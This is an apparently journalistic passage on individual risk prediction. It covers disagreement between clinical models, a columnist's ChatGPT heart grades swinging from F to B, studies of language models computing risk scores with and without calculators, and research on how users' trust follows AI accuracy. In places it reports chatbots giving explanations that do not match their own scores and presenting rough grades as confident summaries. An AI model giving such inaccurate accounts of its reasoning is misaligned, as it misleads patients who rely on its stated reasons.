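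The 0% and the 10% came from the two methods with clearly poor calibration. The two best-calibrated methods, ordinary regression and the neural network, differed by only 0.1 points for this patient. For another patient, they gave 36% and 37%, while the random forest gave 3%. Checking calibration would have removed the most extreme disagreements in these two cases. However, Yusufujiang and colleagues found that even well-calibrated models led to different decisions for some patients near the cut-off.

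Neural networks also vary because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A developer who trains the same network twice on the same patients can get two different models. Each model still gives a patient the same answer every time she enters the same data, unlike a chatbot that grades her heart health differently when she asks again.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this effect by training each of several models 100 times. They used simulated patients, so they knew everyone's true risk. These are the average ranges for people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, again leaving out the most extreme 5% of estimates:

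| Model and training cases | New random start, same data | New sample of data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 500 | 0 points | 26 points |
| Neural networks, 500 | 11–14 points | 39–49 points |
| Logistic regression, 5,000 | 0 points | 8 points |
| Neural networks, 5,000 | 7–9 points | 13–15 points |

All the models were about equally accurate overall. The effect of the random start was just over a quarter as large as that of new data with 500 cases, and more than half as large with 5,000, so Miller and Blume somewhat overstate it when they call the two effects comparable. But a patient would reasonably find it odd that her estimated risk could move by ten points for a reason unrelated to her or to anyone else's health.

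The random start of training rarely changed a decision. With 500 cases, two retrained networks disagreed 6% to 10% of the time about people close to the cut-off, and hardly ever about people far from it. In real data on deaths after a heart attack, the estimates varied most among high-risk patients, who were mostly well above the cut-off anyway. The larger network had more than 33,000 adjustable weights but only 500 or 5,000 patients to learn from, and regression did just as well on the same task. Developers can avoid much of the problem by using regression or averaging the predictions of many retrained networks.

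### Can researchers settle the disagreements?

Similarly accurate models sometimes disagree less about individuals than the worst examples suggest. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that such models of reoffending agreed about individual inmates much more than the theoretical minimum. Where the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest using the lowest predicted risk for each inmate. This favours the inmate, which may be fair when a high score can keep someone in prison. It would be a poor rule in medicine, because the lowest of several well-calibrated estimates will tend to be too low.

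The amount of disagreement also depends on which models researchers compare, so a disagreement figure means little without a list of the models. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), two clinical models differed noticeably for 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, at least one pair differed for 42.4% of subgroups, but not all five met the study's standard for similar accuracy.

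*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) offers a more ambitious answer. When two models give a large group clearly different average risks, researchers can look at what happened to those people, and the results must contradict at least one of the models. In Maria's example, the smoking calculator gives women who smoke and run a 20% risk, and the running calculator gives them 5%. Of these women, 12% had an event, so both calculators are wrong about this group, and researchers can correct both to 12%.

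Each correction makes a model more accurate overall, so the corrections eventually stop, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two fairly accurate models within five points of each other for 95% of people.

This is a strong reply to the idea that a health service must choose arbitrarily between conflicting models. But someone needs both models and enough recorded outcomes from the relevant population. Two models can also agree because both leave out the same important fact. And the method works only on groups, so it can't resolve the disagreement for Maria if she is among the remaining 5%, or if she differs from the other 199 women in some way that matters. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single person.

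### How an uncertain number can still help

A score can improve decisions across a population even if it isn't dependable for every person. Suppose a clinic can offer a drug to 2,000 of the 10,000 women in Maria's example, and the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. If the clinic chooses the women at random, about 200 of them would have had an event, and the drug prevents 50. If it uses the score to choose the 2,000 smokers, 400 would have had an event, and the drug prevents 100. Using the score prevents twice as many events, even though another calculator would give the 200 runners among these smokers a risk of only 5%.

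Barreñada and colleagues argue that a proven benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model, even if another model with the same benefit would recommend a different treatment for some patients. Stern is more cautious. He thinks disagreement between models weakens the case for using them in the care of individuals, but not the economic case for using them to allocate resources. Lemeshow and co-workers likewise thought that intensive-care models were suitable for comparing hospitals or discussing a patient's outlook, but not for deciding on a patient's care.

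The defence seems right for a decision like Maria's. She has to decide whether to take the drug, and without the score she and her doctor would rely on the doctor's impression of similar patients, which has its own reference class problem. If she knows nothing else relevant, following the score is a sensible policy. The defence is much less convincing when a wrong decision is irreversible, as with withdrawing intensive care, or when the patient knows something important that the model doesn't include. It also depends on the score having a real benefit, and some of the 59,400 ovarian cancer models had none, although most of them ranked patients well.

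### What "personalised risk" can mean

Dawid distinguishes "individualized risk", a group frequency applied to one of the group's members, from "individual risk", which would belong to that person alone. Maria's 5%, 10% and 20% are all individualized to some degree, and none of them is a fact about her in the way her height is.

An accurate description of a risk should therefore mention the group. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest telling the patient what the model predicts for 100 people with the same characteristics. A doctor might tell Maria, "Of 100 women your age who smoke, about 20 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. This calculator doesn't account for exercise, and one that does might give you a lower number."

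Riley and colleagues also want developers to calculate a range for each estimate. One calculator for head injuries already gives an example patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. But this range covers only the uncertainty from sampling. Such a range can be narrow even when other sensible models give very different numbers, as the ovarian cancer study shows, so it needs a label listing what it leaves out.

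Another kind of range comes from testing the model on new patients. In one test of a breast cancer model, the results suggested that between 78% and 100% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have a recurrence within five years. For patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the range was about 25% to 45%, so the model's prediction was too low. Such a range can reveal errors that a sampling range would miss, but it describes everyone who got the same score, including people who got it for quite different reasons.

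Developers could also report how much a patient's estimate changes when they retrain the model or build it differently. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that European Union law already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that disagreement between models is a suitable way to measure that performance.

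Not all patients want this information, though Riley and colleagues' patient groups generally did. One member recalled a consultant putting a patient's chance of survival at 70%, and had since begun to question how reliable that number was. They acknowledged that others might not want to know, especially if there was only one treatment. Riley and colleagues don't recommend giving patients a range by default, because a single percentage is already hard to understand and a range may add to a patient's anxiety.

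A range matters most when it crosses a risk level that would change the patient's decision. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy even if his true risk were 10%. A healthy 40-year-old with the same estimate and range might want another test before deciding.

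## Health scores produced by chatbots

A fitted risk model gives a patient the same percentage every time she enters the same answers, though another model might give her a different one. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can also give her a percentage, or a letter grade for her heart, but it may not use a risk model. Unless it calls a calculator, it produces the score by predicting text, as it does the rest of its reply.

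### How a chatbot arrives at a grade

A language model writes a reply one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. As an invented example, suppose the probabilities after "Your heart health grade is" are 40% for C, 30% for D, and 15% each for B and F. A user who asks twice then has about a 30% chance of getting the same grade both times (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.295). The model often writes some reasoning before the grade, so a small early difference, such as which measurement it mentions first, can also change the result.

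Developers can turn down the randomness so that the software always picks the most likely piece. This user would then nearly always get a C, but it would be no more accurate than before, because the 40% is the probability that the software writes "C", not the probability that C is right.

The weights in a model like QRISK3 come from data on patients with known outcomes. A language model learns mainly from text, which can include a lot of medical research, so its estimates may be well informed. But there may be no study of what happened to people who got a C for "heart health" from a chatbot, and such a study would be hard to do because the grade doesn't specify an event or a period.

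Percentages are easier to test, but the ones that language models write out tend to fall on a few values, according to *TRIAGE* (2026). A doctor can't use them to rank patients who get the same value. Researchers can get around this by reading the probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "yes". A 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical data sets found that these probabilities ranked patients better than the written percentages, which are normally all that chatbot users see.

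### One man's grades, from F to B

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a version of its chatbot that could draw on a user's health data. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. In a column that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he writes that the chatbot gave him an F when he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity.

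Fowler sent the report to his doctor, who told him he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the chatbot's analysis "baseless".

When Fowler questioned the grade in the chat, he got an apology and an explanation that the grades were "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". According to the reply, he could get a more useful score by connecting his medical records. He connected them, asked again and got a D.

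Much of the negative assessment depended on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that these estimates can be too low, by an average of 13%. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. ChatGPT still treated the readings as a clear sign of his health.

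He then asked for the grade repeatedly, and it ranged from F to B. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age and sex, or left out recent blood tests it had access to. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, first gave him a C, then grades between a C and a B− when he repeated the question.

OpenAI told Fowler it couldn't reproduce the large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that the company was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots.

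This was one man using an early version of one product, and the individual grades are hard to interpret. His grade rose from F to D when he added his medical records, but the records may not have been the cause, because he had also reworded his request, and the grade later moved further than that on repeat requests. The correct grade is also unclear. His doctor was talking about heart attacks, while VO2 max measures fitness, and an unfit man can still be at low risk. The swings are harder to excuse, because F and B can't both be right, whatever the grade means.

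Another early user had a much better experience, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health*. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, said that a clinical trial had rejected her daughter because of ulcerative colitis. Her daughter gave her records to ChatGPT Health, which suggested that she had a different form of colitis that would not exclude her. It also pointed out a note in an old biopsy report that nobody had followed up on. Doctors would still have to confirm the colitis, but the family could check the note by opening the report, while Fowler had no similar way to check his F.

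### Five sessions, five formulas

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) had found a similar inconsistency in an older version, ChatGPT-4. They simulated 10,000 patients using the seven yes-or-no facts in the TIMI score, which doctors use to judge the risk to patients with chest pain. In five separate sessions, they had ChatGPT-4 score every patient and list the weight it gave each fact.

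TIMI gives one point for each fact. ChatGPT-4 used a different set of weights in every session. This is how it would score a patient with only these three warning signs:

| | TIMI | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated severe chest pain | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Changes on the heart tracing | 1 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
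| Blood marker of heart damage | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Total out of 7 | 3 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.20 | 2.10 |

ChatGPT-4's score differed from the TIMI score in 45% of cases, and from a similar score called HEART in 48% of another 10,000 patients. The averages were almost the same and the correlations were high (0.90 and 0.93), so the differences showed up only in individual patients. About a quarter of the patients ChatGPT-4 rated as low risk were at moderate or high risk according to HEART.

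In a third set, each patient was described by 44 facts. For 44% of these patients, ChatGPT-4 gave no type of diagnosis, such as a heart or lung problem, in more than two of the five sessions. Washington State University's *ChatGPT Fails at Heart Risk Assessment* describes the 44% figure as disagreement about risk levels, but in the paper it refers to diagnoses. The risk scores also varied widely. Among patients with an average score of 4 out of 10, scores from single sessions ranged from 2 to 9.

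The patients were imaginary, so there were no outcomes to show whether TIMI or ChatGPT-4 predicted better. TIMI's equal weights are crude, and some of ChatGPT-4's weights may have been better, but the same patient's score shouldn't change from one chat session to the next.

### Newer models are more consistent, but not always right

With the same data and a fixed prompt, newer models give much more consistent answers. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* tested GPT-5 on patients having surgery for a torn aorta. Across repeated requests, the highest and lowest risk estimates for a patient differed by only about four to five percentage points on average. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, which didn't involve risk scores, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet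 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time after 30 days.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested several systems ten times on 50 cases, asking how urgently each patient needed care. A language model working alone was right every time in 28 cases and wrong every time in 12. It tended to repeat the same mistake, usually rating the case as too urgent. Someone who checked those wrong answers by asking again would therefore have found them reassuringly consistent.

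*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages from GPT-5, a chatbot model, with real outcomes for 175 patients with bleeding in the brain at a Japanese hospital. The researchers gave GPT-5 each patient's clinical data and scan images and asked for the chance of a poor outcome, meaning death or at least moderate disability on leaving hospital. The answers were very consistent over five runs (0.95 on a scale where 1 means no variation between runs). GPT-5 also ranked the patients by risk as well as a conventional model fitted to 352 earlier patients at the same hospital; both had an AUC of 0.85.

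But GPT-5's percentages were generally too low. The researchers measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. For a predicted risk of 80%, the squared difference is 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

In this group, 79.4% of patients had a poor outcome. Giving everyone a 79.4% risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.163, where lower is better. The fitted model's score was 23% lower, or about 0.126. GPT-5's was 17% higher, or about 0.191, so by this measure its individual estimates were worse than giving everyone the same number. With only 175 patients, that comparison is uncertain, and GPT-5's true performance may be slightly better than the constant guess. The older GPT-4.1's score was 13% lower than the constant guess's,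 so a newer model doesn't always give better percentages.

Matsumoto and colleagues also added the fitted model's prediction to the prompt. This made GPT-5's percentages much more accurate, but they were still slightly less accurate than the fitted model's own, so a hospital that wanted only the percentage would have done better to use the fitted model alone.

Language models don't always rank patients so well. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* compared models on five hospital prediction tasks. The average AUC was 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.73 for the much larger DeepSeek R1, and 0.85 for a small model trained on hospital data. DeepSeek R1 predicted death very well (0.94) but did poorly on the other four tasks. *ClinicRealm* found that GPT-5 and a newer DeepSeek model could predict death and readmission without special training, but generally less well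 than conventional models trained on a full set of data.

### What changes when the chatbot uses a calculator

A chatbot can also pass the arithmetic to a validated calculator. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a system that does this with QRISK3. The language model collects the patient's values and sends them to the calculator, which applies its fixed equation and returns a percentage. The language model puts the result into words. A user can ask what would happen if one value changed, and the system runs the calculator again.

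The percentage now comes from a tested formula and no longer varies between runs. But the language model still has to choose a suitable calculator and enter the right values, and a mistake in either will make the result wrong.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) examined these steps separately. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, short notes on 30 imaginary patients and asked for each patient's ten-year risk according to SCORE2, a European heart risk calculator. The models had to work from memory, without the formula.

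The chatbots extracted the patients' details almost perfectly, but their risk percentages were off by 1.2 to 3.2 points on average, and mostly too low. In many answers, the risk category also contradicted the percentage. The two matched in only 38% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% for GPT-5, the most consistent model. When the researchers put the extracted details into the real formula, every model's agreement with a panel of cardiologists rose sharply.

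*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three scores, using real records from 255 patients at a German heart centre. The table shows how well the results of both studies agreed with expert assessments, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

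| | Ferreira Santos and colleagues, short notes | Roeschl and colleagues, hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.15–0.61 | 0.32 |
| Fixed calculator, details extracted by the model | 0.85–0.90 | 0.39 with research papers to consult, 0.78 with experts' instructions |
| Doctors | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The two studies used different measures of agreement. The doctors' 0.52 also covers all 30 imaginary patients, while the other figures in that column cover only the 20 for whom SCORE2 was suitable. Still, the hospital study suggests that a calculator isn't enough when the records are long and messy. For example, models often counted high blood pressure towards a bleeding score even when treatment had brought it below the level the score requires. A calculator can't correct this kind of error, but the experts' instructions told the models exactly what to look for.

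The doctors' low figures are also a reason not to dismiss chatbots, since several language models working alone did at least as well as the average doctor on the short notes. In the hospital study, the doctors' scores came from routine paperwork, not from a test in which they were trying to do their best. Both studies measured whether a model could reproduce an established score, not whether it could predict heart attacks.

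*AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* found that language models without a calculator could accurately compute EuroSCORE II, a complicated estimate of the risk of heart surgery. But most models in the German study did badly on the same score.

Chatbots can also have trouble choosing the right calculator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly ruled out SCORE2 in 55% of the cases where it applied. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models access to calculators and tested them on vague requests like those a real user might make. Even strong models such as Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble picking the right calculator.

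### Have the products improved?

In June 2026, Doximity added calculators to its chatbot for clinicians, as it announced in *Ask*. On 23 July, OpenAI opened its health features to adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can review and correct their conditions and medications, and can let ChatGPT use their records in any conversation. Paying users got a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says physicians tested the features extensively, but ChatGPT "can still make mistakes".

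The announcement includes no figures on how much a health grade varies when a user repeats the question, and no mention of a validated risk calculator. In OpenAI's evaluations, physicians define what a good response should contain. This is a sensible way to test explanations and advice, but it doesn't show whether a percentage is well calibrated.

It is unclear whether Fowler would still get grades from F to B. The newer consistency studies are encouraging, but the researchers supplied the same data and instructions each time, while ChatGPT has to select from a user's records. OpenAI said differences in how ChatGPT weighs those records may explain the variation in grades.

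There is better evidence that inaccurate percentages were still a problem in 2026, since researchers found them in models as recent as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol may do better because it is newer than any OpenAI model named in these studies.

### Why a chatbot's score feels personal

Unlike a Barnum sketch, Fowler's F grade was highly personalised, because it drew on millions of measurements of his body. His watch data was also more relevant than the birth dates used in chatbot horoscopes, but his doctor still thought the grade was wrong.

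Companies have good reasons to connect people's records. One early user quoted by OpenAI said ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline and made them "feel less lost". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude also summarises medical histories and explains test results. A user who has seen a chatbot get her operations and medicines right may reasonably trust its summary, and may then also trust a grade in the same reply.

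A chatbot's wording probably adds to this impression. A calculator usually reports a percentage, while a chatbot writes to "you", answers objections and can apologise for a harsh grade. In the chemotherapy experiment, wording such as "men like you" made the same risk feel more personal. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) notes that both chatbots presented Fowler's grades as meaningful summaries of his heart health rather than uncertain estimates.

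Chatbots also have trouble putting uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and had them choose phrases to describe how likely the event was and how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching its words to the likelihood, but only 0.37 for matching them to the certainty, or 0.57 under another definition of uncertainty. All the models tended to choose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", so a patient might read similar wording whether her estimate was precise or very rough.

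A chatbot can also give fluent reasons for its score. These may be its most persuasive feature, though none of these studies tested the effects of reasons, wording and personal records separately. But the reasons may not explain the score. Roeschl and colleagues asked each model to list the components of its score, then used the official formula to calculate the total from them. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave totals that matched their own components in less than 16% of cases. Matsumoto and colleagues warn that GPT-5's explanations of the fitted model's image data were "post hoc rationalizations", plausible accounts that don't show how the prediction came about.

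A chatbot's reasons for a score are more useful when they include the calculator's name and the values entered into it. If a chatbot tells a woman that QRISK3 puts her at 12% and lists the values it used, she can enter them on the QRISK website and see whether she gets the same result.

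## How far users' trust follows measured accuracy

Checking a score on the QRISK website doesn't tell a user how much to trust QRISK3. To test whether people trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, researchers need to know when a system is right. Most therefore study yes-or-no advice or factual answers, which they can mark as correct or incorrect. Applying their results to risk percentages requires some care.

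### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the accuracy users think a system has, minus its measured accuracy. The sleep scorer thought an AI was right on 95% of arousals, but 62% of its suggestions matched the standard used to train it, so the estimate was 33 percentage points too high. An average like this can hide mistakes in individual cases, so researchers also measure the share of wrong advice people follow (overreliance) and the share of right advice they reject (underreliance).

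Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 70. Three users all put its accuracy at 70%, and each follows its advice 70 times:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 100 |
| Omar | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
| Petra | 40 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 40 |

On average, all three trust the AI exactly as much as it deserves. But Omar follows 70% of its advice whether or not it is right, so he accepts 70% of the wrong advice and rejects 30% of the right advice. If he had followed the AI every time, he would have made 70 correct decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which people follow two-thirds of the advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their decisions could be right from 33.3% to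 100% of the time, depending on which advice they follow.

In the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the simulated AI was right in 73% of cases, and participants accepted 73% of its suggestions. Their final decisions were also right 73% of the time. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of advice people follow, and *x* the share of all cases in which they follow right advice. People decide correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so their accuracy is 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*x*. With the published averages, *x* is about 0.60. Participants therefore accepted about half of the wrong advice and rejected nearly a fifth of the right advice, even though their average acceptance rate equaled the AI's accuracy.

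Even these counts can mislead, because someone who agrees with the advice may have made the same decision without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases where a person's first decision differs from the advice. In the drop-out experiment, people who decided before seeing the advice changed their minds in only 35% of such cases, and much of their agreement with the AI came from having already made the same decision.

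A risk of 12% is neither right nor wrong for one person, so researchers can't count errors in risk scores this way. A better option is the test from the first section, in which they improve or worsen a model and see whether people's trust changes.

### Why experience seldom corrects trust in a risk score

People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing whether it was right, but they get much less of this feedback on a ten-year risk score.

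Suppose two calculators put a woman's ten-year risk of a heart attack at 10% and 20%, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. Ten years pass without a heart attack. The chance of this was 90% if her risk was 10%, and 80% if it was 20%. The odds are now 9 to 8 in favour of the lower figure, so her confidence in it should rise from 50% to 53%. A heart attack would have been slightly stronger evidence, moving the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the higher figure.

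Each further decade without an event would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8 again. She would need 25 uneventful decades to be 95% sure that her risk is 10% rather than 20%. A researcher can get better evidence from 100 people with the same score. If ten of them have an event, the odds are about 39 to 1 in favour of 10%.

The outcome also comes late, and often nobody connects it to the score. By then the woman may have changed her phone, her doctor and the app. If she took a statin after seeing a risk score of 20% and stayed well, the score may have been too high or the drug may have worked, but most likely she was among the 80 in 100 who would have stayed well anyway. She may still feel that ten healthy years prove the calculator was wrong.

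*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) notes that people can judge a system's accuracy more easily when its errors are consistent and follow a simple rule. For example, users can easily learn that a spelling checker always rejects a particular surname. A risk score's errors only become visible in a table of many people's outcomes.

### Fifteen skin lesions and no diagnoses

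*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 418 people, a representative sample from the United Kingdom, who each saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers knew which predictions were right but did not tell them.

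The researchers randomly varied the introduction. Some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The study also used five sets of lesions, and the AI did better on some than on others.

Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with several measures of the AI's performance. They concluded that the lesions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The table shows how much of the variation between participants each one accounted for:

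| | Ratings: lesions seen | Ratings: introduction | Gap: lesions seen | Gap: introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in the AI | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in single predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The conclusion depends on the gap between ratings and performance, which can change even if people notice no difference in accuracy. If everyone gives a rating of 70, the gap is zero for people who saw a set with 70% accuracy and 20 points for people who saw a set with 50% accuracy. The ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed. In those ratings, the lesions and the introduction had about the same small influence on how people judged single predictions. People's existing inclination to trust AI, which the researchers measured before describing the system, was a more consistent predictor.

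Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that people's judgements became more realistic over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that people didn't improve, because the statistical model of how the gap changed over time didn't work properly. But improvement would have been surprising, since people never learned the diagnosis for any of the cases.

### One mistake in fourteen

Seeing an AI make a mistake changes people's trust in it, though not always in proportion to how much the mistake reveals about the AI's accuracy. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators as they each watched an AI classify 14 images. Some saw no mistakes, while the rest saw the AI wrongly flag one harmless image at the start, at the end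 or at a random point, and the mistake was either minor or severe.

The AI was therefore right about 13 of 14 images in every group that saw a mistake. Yet average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.27 in the groups assigned to minor mistakes and 3.03 in those assigned to severe ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came at the end. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

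It is reasonable to trust a system less after a severe mistake, since a false alarm in a military operation could lead to deaths. The order of the images is harder to defend as a reason, because a late mistake is no stronger evidence of inaccuracy than an early one. But lateness alone doesn't seem to have lowered trust, which averaged 3.35 after a minor mistake at the end and 3.11 after mistakes at the start. The combined effect of timing and severity was also less certain when the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes (*p* = 0.08), and the clear differences between groups were all in the military scenario.

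A nurse who gets sepsis alerts sees false alarms every week, so her trust in the alerts may rise and fall with their accuracy. But someone who gets a score for ten-year heart disease risk will probably never see it make an obvious mistake.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on how visible mistakes affect trust. In its first study, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Participants first saw how accurate the model was over 15 students, how accurate they were themselves, both, or neither. Then they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay.

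The model predicted better than the participants and would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. The researchers found the same pattern in three more studies, including two in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

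These people had some reason to lose confidence in the model, which missed by about 23 percentile points on average, probably more than they had expected. But they were wrong to bet on human predictions, which missed by about 27. Their confidence in the model had dropped after they saw its results, while their confidence in themselves had hardly changed after they saw their own. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

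*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference among people who had not seen any mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some were told it came from "an algorithm" and others that it came from earlier participants. The fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess towards the advice, much like *w* in the breast cancer example, averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the earlier participants. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and to 149 with other people's.

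The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had moved their estimates further toward the advice. But both groups received the same advice, so the extra trust in the algorithm came from its label, not its accuracy. In a later experiment, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

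The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose a human. Broadly, people start out willing to trust an algorithm and become less willing once they see its mistakes, though Logg and colleagues also cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make errors.

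Many women doubt their cancer risk estimates, although this summary implies high trust in risk scores, whose mistakes people rarely see. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis of 163 studies from the section on invented predictions, offers a possible reason. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to feel that medical diagnosis needs personalisation.

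A health score may therefore start at a disadvantage however accurate it is. But the meta-analysis compares preferences for AI and humans without relating them to measured accuracy, so it can't show how often people were wrong to prefer a human. It also found a stronger preference for AI in what people said than in what they did.

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing algorithm aversion, such as letting people adjust the algorithm's advice (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on such methods and reports a modest average effect of 0.23. But using an algorithm more improves decisions only if the algorithm is better than the person. A method that made people follow Epic's first sepsis model more often would reduce aversion, but it would not necessarily improve their decisions.

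### Confidence in the answers of language models

Language models can sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to judge answers from three models. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

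On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUCs show:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's internal probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of people's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

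The model's internal probabilities contained useful information that people did not get from the text. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising right answers.

The overestimates may partly result from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a spread of internal probabilities, so they included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. Someone who expected a model to do as well as usual would have guessed too high. The models are also old, and people who overestimated GPT-3.5's accuracy might be about right if they made the same estimate for a current model. But even if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, people who can't tell which answers are wrong will still accept most of its mistakes.

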